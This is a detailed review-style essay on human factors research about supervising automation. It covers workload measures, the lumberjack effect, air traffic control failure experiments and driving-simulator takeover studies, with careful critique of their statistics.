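Heart rate goes up as mental work gets harder. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* describes stepwise increases as drivers take on more difficult listening tasks, both in simulators and on the road. Researchers also record heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Both measures can be recorded continuously without interrupting the driver. But steering also takes physical effort, which *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving* gives as a reason why heart rates in manual and automated driving are hard to compare. A lower heart rate in an automated car may only reflect less physical effort.

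Eye trackers record where people look, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also react to light, so Gouraud and colleagues used only measurements taken while people were looking at the main screen. Average pupil diameter was 3.93 millimetres when people were focused and 3.75 when their minds were wandering. The values within each state varied by about 0.6 millimetres, far more than the difference between the averages, so a single reading is weak evidence of whether a supervisor is focused. Some other studies have found wider pupils during mind wandering. Gaze direction is easier to interpret, but people can look straight at an instrument without taking in what it shows.

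The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The simplest scoring method averages the six ratings. The questionnaire is cheap and quick, but people usually rate a whole session after it ends, and the average can hide large differences between the ratings. For example, a hypothetical bored supervisor who gives 75 out of 100 for effort and frustration and 15 for everything else scores 35, the same as someone who answers 35 throughout.

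Low ratings of mental demand are especially hard to interpret in a supervisor. Each time Gouraud and colleagues asked people about their thoughts, they also asked a single question about mental demand, answered on a five-point scale. With both autopilots, people gave lower ratings when their minds had wandered than when they were focused. A low rating can therefore mean that the task leaves plenty of attention free, or that the person has stopped doing the task. Experiments with failing automation can test whether such ratings predict how well people take over.

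### From a probe to an intervention

Hearing a tone and pressing a button uses little working memory, so passing the tone test shows at most that a supervisor could notice a failure, not that they could diagnose it.

One experiment came closer to the supervisor's real job by measuring the brain's response to the automation's mistakes. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) analysed brain recordings from 18 people supervising a simulated aircraft that steered around obstacles and chose the wrong side 40% of the time. Each person judged 300 choices over two days. The simulation froze as it announced the aircraft's choice of left or right, and after one second the person could say whether the choice was correct.

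From about 160 to 450 milliseconds after the announcement, theta activity, a slow brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second, was stronger for the machine's wrong choices than for its correct ones, so the brain was distinguishing between them within half a second. A later part of the response was weaker for errors, although the researchers had expected it to be stronger. People judged 97.6% of the choices correctly and did no worse at the end of a session, even though their sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. Theta activity after the announcements fell over the same period, so a change in brain activity does not necessarily mean worse performance.

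Supervisors rarely get conditions as favourable as those in Somon and colleagues' study. The display signalled when to pay attention, the freeze gave participants unlimited time, and everything they needed was on the screen. They had to recognise a familiar kind of error, but not find its cause or correct it.

Other evidence suggests that mental load does affect interventions, some more than others. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers doing a listening task as well took over with a slightly smaller safety margin when the automation silently failed on a bend, and the timing of their responses varied more. Steering back into the lane is a well-practised skill. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* describes the hypothesis that mental load harms the parts of driving that need deliberate control but does not affect automatic ones. If so, a supervisor who responds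 promptly to every tone could still lack the capacity to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and a pilot who misses tones might still carry out a practised recovery correctly.

None of these studies supports a general figure for how much capacity a supervisor has left. The measures are in milliseconds, microvolts, millimetres, heartbeats and rating points, and none has a known value for "nothing left" or "everything free". Researchers can only compare conditions, and the result depends on the measure. In van der Heiden and colleagues' experiment, automated driving fell about 60% of the way from the still picture to manual driving on the brain measure, but only about 12% on average button-press time. The second figure comes from nine people and is very uncertain, but there is no obvious reason why the two should agree.

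More precise instruments would not solve this. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* found good to excellent reliability for all five measures of mental demand it tested in four cars on real highways. As its title indicates, this demand had more than one dimension. A person can have a slow heartbeat while thinking hard, or hear well with little working memory to spare.

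To use any of these measures to predict whether a supervisor will intervene successfully, researchers would have to take readings, make the automation fail immediately after each one, and compare the readings with the outcomes. They would need to test familiar and unfamiliar failures separately, because the two require different amounts of capacity.

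## Laboratory experiments with failing automation

Psychologists have deliberately made automation fail in experiments since at least the late 1970s. In the usual experiment, people learn a task, do it for a while with a machine that works well, and then have to take over when the machine fails. The experimenter scores their takeover on accuracy (whether they do what the automation failed to do) and speed.

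Comparing people whose automation has failed with people who did the task by hand all along shows how much worse people perform after relying on a machine. Many experiments instead compare two degrees of automation. They can show that people are slower to take over from a more capable machine, but not how either group would have performed without one.

Average response times leave out the worst cases, because a participant who never steps in has no response time.

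The order of phases in an experiment could also affect how people cope with failures, through either practice or fatigue. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants in an air traffic control experiment handle more than fifteen aircraft at a time. They work for eight minutes with a high degree of automation, then eight with ordinary tools, and then eight with high automation that malfunctions. The malfunctions therefore always come when participants are most practised and most tired.

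### From single experiments to a meta-analysis

Early results mostly supported Bainbridge. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators who had been out of the control loop reacted slowly and inaccurately. They also cite one by Carmody and Gluckman in which people lost much of their understanding when more of a complex task was automated.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, until the system failed. People with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from a shift from actively working through information to passively taking it in. Reported workload did not change significantly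 with the degree of automation, so the slow decisions probably had more to do with what people knew than with how busy they had been.

If passivity is the problem, an intermediate degree of automation might avoid it by keeping the person involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, explored this idea by comparing a range of designs for one control task. This time, situation awareness and workload both tended to rise with the level of automation, but recovery from failures hardly changed.

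Experiments in this field are often small, and their results disagree, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Their conclusion is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the effect: a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

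Few of the 18 experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that every step up in automation came with better performance, −1 means that every step up came with worse performance, and 0 means that the two had no consistent relation. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after returning to manual control, −0.29 for situation awareness, and −0.24 for workload, which just missed statistical significance.

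Two conditions got different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. A 30-second delay that narrowly missed significance would therefore count less than a significant one-second delay. The averages show how consistently automation harms recovery, but not by how many seconds.

The most influential result concerns a boundary between automation that gathers and analyses information, such as the chime that sounds as an aircraft nears its cleared height, and automation that chooses or carries out actions, such as the autopilot that levels off by itself. Six experiments compared systems across this boundary, but not all of them measured return to manual. The average correlation with return to manual was −0.90, which seems to rest on just two experiments, both from papers that Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another member of the team, had co-written. The team suggested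 that choosing actions oneself helps to maintain situation awareness. The boundary is plausible because it fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but the −0.90 makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

### Whether the effect extends to professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that the evidence came mostly from students doing simplified tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments had other participants. Two recruited military personnel for tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, one tested air traffic controllers, and one tested airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured how well people performed when they returned to manual control, and it found no significant effect of automation. Endsley later pointed out that the 20 controllers had done somewhat worse with an unreliable aid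 than by hand, though chance could explain the difference.

The same critics then tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a far more realistic setting, a full-scope simulator that reproduces a whole control room (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Eight crews of three worked through procedures with four degrees of computer support, starting from none, and had to deal with a valve stuck open. More support did not significantly change their workload or how well they handled the fault, and their situation awareness went up.

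Wickens and colleagues replied that this did not test the lumberjack effect, because the valve had failed, not the automation. A computer that guides people through a procedure should help them with a broken valve, just as a working autopilot helps a crew with an engine fire. A proper test would have made the computer suggest a wrong step or shut down. They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

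The measure of situation awareness is also questionable. Operators rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Crews rated themselves as further out of the loop when there was more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

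Endsley supported most of these objections in 2024 but not the one about the valve, because many real problems with automation begin in the equipment it controls. She added that every scenario involved a valve stuck open, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. They also answered the awareness questions only at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has a sufficiently validated measure of situation awareness for process control. That is a fair reason to try a new measure, but it doesn't make the result more reliable.

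The nuclear experiment had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If more automation harmed recovery by half a standard deviation of the differences between a crew's scores in two conditions, a simple comparison of those conditions with eight crews would have a little under one chance in four of detecting the harm. The effect would have to be more than twice as large to give an 80% chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that professionals avoid the lumberjack effect, and the meta-analysis included too few professionals to show that they are subject to it. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged the lack of real operators and called the question open.

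### Six failures among thirty conflicts

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more participants than most in this field. They also regularly measured each person's state in the minutes before the automation failed, so their experiment is one of the few that connect spare capacity with an actual intervention.

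The 204 participants, undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, controlled a simulated sector of airspace that usually held about eight aircraft. They accepted aircraft entering the sector, handed over those leaving it, and looked for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft on course to come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Participants resolved a conflict by selecting both aircraft, which made one of them climb 1,000 feet.

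Half the participants had a lower degree of automation, which coloured every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass each other safely, so the participant still had to judge each pair and resolve any conflicts. For the other participants, the automation resolved conflicts without the participant's approval, by moving one aircraft to a greater height as soon as the participant had accepted the second of the pair.

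All participants worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in all, plus 18 near misses in which two aircraft came close but stayed legally separated. The automation handled 24 of the conflicts and failed to act on six, the same six in both groups. During these silent failures, the display still showed the automation as active, and no alarm sounded until the two aircraft were already too close.

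Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. At 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The difference was just under half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a good deal. If response times in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with higher automation would have about a 63% chance of being slower than one with lower automation.

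The higher-automation group did not resolve significantly fewer of the missed conflicts. Most people who were 12 seconds late in this simulation were presumably still in time, but a driver who was 12 seconds late in reacting to a bend would be too late.

Loss of manual skill can't explain much of the delay, because all participants had spent an hour that day judging whether pairs of aircraft would conflict and another half hour controlling traffic by hand. More likely, the lower-automation group responded faster because they had been judging and resolving conflicts throughout, as the failure required. Some of their speed may also have come from a lower threshold for stepping in, since they raised more false alarms, "resolving" near misses that needed no action. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. They also had no group working by hand throughout, so the 12.1 seconds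 is the added delay under higher automation compared with lower automation.

### Workload, fatigue and trust before a failure

The simulation paused every three minutes for participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. Each failure came about three minutes after one of these pauses. For each failure, Griffiths and colleagues averaged a participant's last two ratings and compared that with the person's average over all 30 pauses. To measure differences between people, they compared each person's overall average with the sample average.

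Changes within a person mattered more than differences between people. Participants were "1.75 times less likely" to resolve the missed conflict when their workload was one point above their own average, and 1.40 times less likely when their fatigue rose by one point. When their trust rose by one point, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve it. None of these changes predicted how fast people responded across the two groups.

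It is easy to misread the factor of 1.75. Dividing an 80% chance of success by 1.75 gives 46%, which would be a collapse. But the factor comes from a logistic model, which normally yields odds ratios, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

- at an assumed 80% chance, the odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4
- one extra point of workload reduces them to 4 / 1.75 = 2.29
- the new chance is 2.29 / (1 + 2.29), or about 70%

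On this reading, a one-point rise in workload lowers a person's chance of catching a failure by about 10 percentage points, though the drop depends on the starting chance. A participant with a 95% chance would fall only to 92%, and one with a 50% chance would fall to 36%. From 80%, a one-point rise in fatigue would lower the chance to 74%, and a one-point rise in trust would raise it to 84%. These effects are large enough to matter in a control room, but far too small to predict which failures a person will miss.

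These results also do not prove that workload caused the misses. Participants faced the same six failures, and some of these may have come at busy moments when the conflict was also harder to see. Workload and misses would then rise together even if feeling busy did not cause any misses. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between failures, so it could not rule this out.

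Participants in both groups missed more failures when their workload rose. Young and Stanton's theory is that attention shrinks when people have too little to do. If underload were the main danger in this task, participants should have missed more failures when their workload fell, particularly with higher automation. However, workload was only slightly lower with higher automation, a difference that chance could explain. The task was probably never quiet enough to test the theory properly, since participants always had aircraft to accept and hand over.

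### Results that did not replicate

Griffiths's team had got different results from a similar experiment in 2022, with 102 students from the same university and only the higher degree of automation. Participants took over more slowly when their trust rose above their own average, by 9.79 seconds per point among those who trusted the automation most. Rising fatigue made people faster, by 5.24 seconds per point, but only if they were less tired than the rest of the sample. Workload did not affect how quickly they took over.

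In 2025 neither the trust effect nor the fatigue effect reappeared in the group with the same automation, but workload now had an effect. Griffiths and colleagues report that the two groups performed about equally well, so the extra hour of judging conflicts in 2025 probably does not explain the change. The 2025 participants reported more fatigue and a higher workload, which may have made a workload effect easier to detect and left fewer people in the rested range where more fatigue had seemed to help.

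Chance may also have played a part. The main 2025 analysis tested four ratings against both accuracy and speed, looking at differences between people, changes within a person, and the combination of the two. Of these 24 tests, about one would be expected to come out significant by chance if there were no real effects. Four did, all for accuracy. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all four results, but any one of them could be a false positive. The effect of workload needs another replication before it is used as the basis for a system.

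Such systems are the practical aim of this work. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a workplace could respond when an operator's state makes a missed failure more likely, for example by rescheduling tasks or changing the degree of automation. Giving the automation more work may relieve an overloaded operator, but judging by the same experiment, it would also make the operator slower to respond if the automation then failed.

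### Cognitive lock-up

In Griffiths's experiments, the failures came one at a time. In a real plant or aircraft, one failure often causes others, and people may keep working on the first problem and neglect later ones, a tendency psychologists call cognitive lock-up.

Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 students monitor simulated flight and engine displays resembling those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and then an engine. According to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, students with better working memory corrected the first failure faster and switched to the second faster. Working memory and the ability to sustain attention mattered more in handling the second failure than the first.

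This pattern makes sense if an unsolved problem continues to occupy working memory. Someone halfway through diagnosing an autopilot fault holds a few readings and a possible explanation in mind. To deal with an engine problem as well, they must either drop these and start the diagnosis again later, or keep them and think about the engine with their remaining capacity. A person with more working memory capacity would lose less in either case.

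Finishing one repair before turning to the next problem can have serious consequences, even if each problem is manageable by itself. Suppose, with invented times, that the autopilot fault takes 20 seconds to fix, and that the engine fails 5 seconds into the repair and needs a response within 12 seconds. Someone who finishes with the autopilot first will reach the engine 3 seconds too late.

Jipp's experiment compared people with different abilities, so it can't show that improving working memory would prevent lock-up. The autopilot always failed before the engine, so the type of fault may also have contributed to the difference between the two responses. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, the working memory span of thirteen pilots did not predict how many alarms they missed. The two results are compatible if working memory matters more for switching from one problem to another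 than for hearing an alarm.

Jipp suggested choosing and training operators for working memory, flexibility and sustained attention. The value of the training is doubtful, because evidence indicates that practice does not enlarge working memory in general. She also suggested that the automation should rank the failures and tell the operator which is most urgent. This would leave the operator with less to do, but it depends on the ranking system still working when other things have failed.

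### Tools for checking the automation

In 2024, Griffiths's co-author Vanessa Bowden tested an aid for supervisors who suspect that something is wrong. She worked with David Long and Shayne Loft, again using simulated air traffic control. Participants could, if they wished, call up a line on the display to check whether two aircraft were going to conflict. The automation worked perfectly until it failed once.

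People who had the tool stepped in sooner after the failure and raised fewer false alarms than people with the same automation and no tool. But they were slower than participants who had the tool and did the task by hand. Both groups with the tool began using it on the conflict at about the same time, so those with automation apparently noticed the problem just as early. Bowden and her colleagues suggested that they then lost time deciding whether to believe the automation, which had never been wrong and indicated no conflict, or the tool, which showed one.

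A checking tool gives the supervisor evidence that does not fit their frame, but the supervisor still has to give up the belief that the automation has everything under control. The tool can therefore shorten the search for information without removing the hesitation that follows.

A voluntary tool also takes attention to use. Operators gain nothing from it unless they check some pairs of aircraft, but checking every pair would mean doing the automation's job again. Displays that always show the automation's reasoning, an approach usually called transparency, are meant to avoid this trade-off.

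### Students, frequent failures and the working professional

Griffiths's participants faced a failure every 15 minutes on average, and their automation got one conflict in five wrong. People in such an experiment soon learn that the machine makes mistakes, so they have a reason to keep checking it. Professionals whose system has worked for years have little reason to expect a failure on any particular day, so they will probably take longer to notice one and may at first explain it away.

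Loft, who co-wrote both Griffiths studies, has criticised his own experiments because participants get a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, he has seen operators learn the circumstances in which their systems become unreliable, which lets them predict when they will need to step in.

Professionals recognise patterns that students have to work out piece by piece, so they should understand a familiar failure faster and with less load on working memory. Experiments with students and frequent failures may therefore make noticing a failure look too easy and understanding it look too hard. Because these errors work in opposite directions, no standard allowance can convert the 12.1 seconds into a figure for licensed controllers.

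Comparisons between designs may carry over to experts better than the takeover times themselves. If people take over more slowly from automation that acts by itself than from automation that only points things out, because they have stopped judging and acting, the same could be true of experts. Students can also stand in for experts on some questions. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from the US nuclear regulator's Human Performance Test Facility, reports that novices can help to identify safety concerns related to workload in nuclear control rooms. This doesn't mean that they would diagnose a plant fault the way a licensed operator would.

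An experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce some long-term effects of working with automation. Griffiths's participants had practised by hand that same day, so the results do not measure the skill that operators lose over months of only monitoring. An experiment this short also cannot give students the trust that operators develop over ten years with a reliable machine.

The most realistic test would expose each experienced operator to a single unexpected failure, but it would yield only one observation per operator because the same failure can't surprise anyone twice. Griffiths and colleagues could collect up to 1,224 observations from 204 students by giving each student six failures. With one failure each, the students would have provided 204 observations and the eight nuclear crews would have provided eight.

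## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

Drivers usually have far less time to take over than the students in Griffiths's simulated airspace. A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres per second, so researchers measure drivers' responses in seconds and tenths of seconds.

The engineering body SAE International distinguishes six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere), of which Levels 2 and 3 are relevant here. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout, watching the road and stepping in whenever necessary, with or without an alert. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must be available to take over when the car meets a situation it can't handle and issues a takeover request.

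In the usual experiment, a volunteer practises switching the automation on and off, then lets the simulated car drive for several minutes, often while doing something else. An obstacle then appears, an alert sounds, and the driver has a fixed time budget before the car hits the obstacle. Budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds are the most common. The simulator records when the driver first intervenes, which many researchers define as turning the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10%.

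### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. Conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread among drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so a slow average usually means that some drivers were very slow.

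Comparisons within the same study give a better idea of what slows drivers down. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer when using a handheld device, but only 0.29 seconds longer when doing a hands-free visual task. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over, and 1.35 seconds slower when they had more time available to do so.

The last result shows why the overall mean is a poor measure of how fast people can respond. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds available took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds after 3.04. The drivers with more time used about half of the extra seconds and kept the rest as a margin. People who have time check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel. Drivers may therefore respond slowly by sensible choice, or quickly because the situation is already dangerous.

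The figure of 2.72 seconds is the average time drivers take to first touch the controls, and many need longer. It is therefore not the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, although *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes it as generally considered to be. Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate crash risk or set time budgets.

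The mean is also probably too low for a driver who has never had to take over before, since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people more than once. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, which may have raised the mean, because people have less reason to hurry when nobody can get hurt.

Tasks that load working memory made no significant difference to average takeover time. Working memory may still matter to a driver taking over. Reaching for the wheel is a practised movement, so any shortage of working memory is more likely to show in what the driver does next.

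### What drivers do with the controls

*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) separates the timeliness of a takeover from its quality. Measures of quality include how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how far the car strays from its lane, whether it crashes, and the shortest time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nobody changed speed or direction. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Cao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that this makes findings hard to combine.

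In an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers given a harder secondary task returned their hands to the wheel just as quickly but drove worse afterwards. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, cite this as a sign that the difficult part of a takeover is perceiving and thinking, not moving.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments and found that drivers took over less well when they had been doing other activities, particularly ones that use the same resources as driving, such as reading, which also requires vision. They found only weak evidence that having less time to take over worsened performance. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference, at least in the forms that researchers had tried.

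*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) argues from several experiments that spare capacity and mental load affect takeover quality more than situation awareness does. In one, by Agrawal and Peeta, drivers' situation awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on how sharply they responded, while mental stress made both worse. The paper may separate these factors too sharply, because a driver who has been reading needs spare capacity to build situation awareness from almost nothing in a few seconds. A questionnaire may also measure situation awareness too crudely to show its effect.

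### Eight seconds to avoid a stationary car

Schnebelen and colleagues gave each driver a single critical takeover, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. They recruited 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 and analysed data from 113. The car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary car, and the takeover request sounded. The stationary car was 8 seconds away, or about 244 metres.

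Two cars were approaching from behind in the left lane at 120 km/h. The driver could see both in the mirror at first, but three seconds after the request the nearer one entered the blind spot. The driver therefore had five seconds from the end of the text to find this car and judge its speed. The driver could then move between the two cars, slow down and move over behind both, or stop.

Fifty of the 113 drivers (44%) hit something, usually the nearer of the two fast cars. The true failure rate may be slightly higher, because some of the five excluded drivers lost control, swerved into the emergency lane or never responded, while others had technical problems. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass.

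Eight seconds was ample time to brake. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. A driver who did nothing for three seconds could have stopped in the remaining 153 metres at about 3.1 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. A driver who did nothing for five seconds would have needed about 5.1 metres per second squared, which an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. Most of the drivers who crashed apparently reacted soon enough but moved into an occupied lane. A study that measured only takeover time could have counted many of them as successes.

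### Which drivers crashed

The drivers also took nine tests of attention, coordination and thinking, and reported their age and driving experience. This gave 15 measures per person. Schnebelen and colleagues compared statistical models using every possible combination of these measures, 32,767 in all, and selected one with five.

| Measure | Size of one standard deviation | Change in the odds of avoiding a collision |
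|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | 2 levels | +56% |
| Following a moving target with a mouse | 8.87 percentage points | +42% |
| Distance driven per year | 17,584 km | +24% |
| Cancelling a movement already begun | 39.3 milliseconds faster | −34% |
| Accuracy in ignoring distracting arrows | 2.79 percentage points | −30% |

Spatial working memory, measured with the Corsi task, was the strongest predictor. In this task, squares light up one after another on a grid, and the person repeats the sequence. Schnebelen and colleagues present the percentages as changes in the probability of success, but, like Griffiths's figures, they should apply to the odds. A driver with the sample's average 56% chance of success would then have about a 66% chance if they could remember two more squares.

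The model correctly classified 80 of the 113 drivers (71%), including 50 of the 63 who succeeded but only 30 of the 50 who crashed. Predicting success for every driver would have been correct 56% of the time.

The gain of 15 percentage points is probably an overestimate. A model with all 15 measures made 45 errors, only five fewer than predicting that every driver would succeed. The chosen model made 33, but it was the best of 32,767 combinations of measures tried on the same drivers, and a model selected that way usually does well partly by luck. To check for this, the team shuffled the five selected measures among drivers 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well as the original. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team did not repeat the search for each shuffle, so the check cannot show how well the best model would have done by chance. The model would have to be tested on new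 drivers to find out how much of the gain is real.

On any single test, drivers who avoided a collision differed little from those who did not. They did better on the Corsi task (p = 0.03) and were slower to cancel a movement (p = 0.04), but neither difference would remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The Corsi difference was slightly over 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups' scores overlapped about as much as those of Griffiths's groups.

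Spatial memory plausibly mattered in this scenario because, once the nearer car had entered the blind spot, the driver had to remember it was there while deciding how to respond to the obstacle. Drivers who succeeded also scored higher on situation awareness, which was measured by asking them afterwards which vehicles they had seen at the moment of the request. But by then, drivers who had hit the nearer car would have known about it whether or not they had seen it at that moment.

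A second working memory test, in which people compared each coloured square in a stream with an earlier one, was not retained in the model. The result may therefore concern memory for places more than working memory in general. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues further complicates this interpretation. Drivers with better working memory steered more steadily when they had nothing else to do before the takeover, but mental flexibility mattered when drivers were busy with another task.

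### Why self-control might have been a disadvantage

Surprisingly, the model linked better inhibition, the ability to suppress distractions and unwanted movements, to more crashes. Attentional control theory would suggest the opposite, because in that theory anxiety harms performance partly by weakening inhibition.

Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that people with strong inhibition shut out the road while they read and were then slow to shift their attention away from the text. They might have kept looking at the side screen after it went blank, or ignored the mirrors as a distraction from the road ahead. Some drivers in the earlier experiment that supplied the scenario did keep looking at the screen, but nobody has shown that these were the drivers with strong inhibition, and the 2025 analysis included no eye-tracking.

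Other results from the same experiment give the explanation little support. If drivers had trouble switching from text to road, the test of switching between tasks should have predicted success, and it did not. Schnebelen and colleagues reply that the test was fairly simple and that the two-second gap before the alert made switching easier. But the gap also counts against the explanation, because it gave drivers with strong inhibition time to shift their attention away from the text.

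The accuracy score for ignoring distracting arrows is weak evidence. Each person did 80 trials, so a standard deviation of 2.79 percentage points is about two trials. A driver who made two fewer mistakes would have 30% lower odds of avoiding a collision, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference reflects a lasting trait. The other measure, how quickly a person can cancel a movement, is less fragile but suggests a different explanation. Someone who cancels movements easily might break off a manoeuvre halfway through, though this is equally untested.

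Comparing drivers who read with drivers who only watch the road would help to test whether strong inhibition harms takeovers by protecting the reading task. If it does, the disadvantage should disappear without that task. Peng and colleagues found no link between inhibition and takeovers when drivers did a listening task and could keep their eyes on the road. That fits the explanation, but their study also used a different test of inhibition and several takeovers per driver.

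### From predicting success to causing it

A memory score can predict success in the simulator even if better memory doesn't cause it. Drivers who remember more squares may also process information faster, have more practice with screens or try harder in a laboratory, and any of these could help them. Age is a less likely explanation, because it was among the 15 measures and dropped out of the model. Schnebelen and colleagues also varied the order of the sessions, so some drivers took the memory tests after the simulated drive, when they might still have been thinking about a crash.

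Stronger evidence comes from varying how much capacity the same driver has available. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Callum Mole and colleagues had twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervise a simulated car going round bends at about 18 miles per hour. Each volunteer did 192 trials of 15 seconds, and in every trial the steering failed silently and the car began to drift. In half the trials, the volunteers also listened to a stream of letters and counted the target letters.

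The researchers measured the safety margin as the time left before the car would cross the edge of the lane. With 2 seconds available and no listening task, their model gives an average margin of about 1.05 seconds. Counting letters reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds (plausible range 0.01 to 0.19). It also made drivers' first steering correction about 12% smaller at the same level of urgency. Because the same people drove with and without the task, differences in ability cannot explain the change.

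These effects are small on average but matter more when time is short. For a fault that leaves the driver 2 seconds, the model predicts that the car will leave the lane 1.3% of the time without the listening task and 4.4% with it. So mental load harms takeovers, at least slightly, even when the response is a simple correction. The experiment cannot separate the effects of working memory load from those of divided attention, since counting letters uses both. Drivers also did not have to choose between lanes, which is where a shortage of working memory ought to hurt most.

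Mole and colleagues also estimated that about 61% of the variation in safety margins was within drivers, who responded differently to similar faults from one trial to the next, and about 35% was between drivers. In that task, even a perfect test of lasting ability could have explained only the variation between drivers. Schnebelen's drivers each faced only one emergency, so nobody knows how many of the 50 who crashed would have crashed again.

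The lane-exit figures are a best case because drivers who meet a fault every 15 seconds expect the next one. When Mole and colleagues added a second to the response, roughly the delay for a first takeover in Zhang's meta-analysis, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of faults. The prediction was for a car that stopped turning on a typical British bend, where the driver would have 1.6 seconds before leaving the lane on a rural road and 2.7 seconds on a motorway.

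### Watching the road and still crashing

Some drivers do nothing even when they have time to react, are paying attention and can see clearly. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers, all Volvo Cars employees, in real cars on a test track. Each driver followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour while the automation steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then swerved, and about three seconds before impact the driver had a full view of an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane.

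The car would not brake or steer around the object for 76 of the drivers, and 21 of them (28%) hit it while looking at it. The researchers had told drivers that they were responsible for supervising the car, and some had attended a lesson on its limitations about a week earlier. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and in some conditions their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent the crashes.

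In the first of the two experiments without automatic braking, the five drivers who crashed looked at the road throughout the last five seconds. On average, they rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the eleven who avoided the bag. One driver who crashed had almost steered but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done. A few also said that hitting something in a controlled test was probably not dangerous, and people would surely take more care with a real car in the lane.

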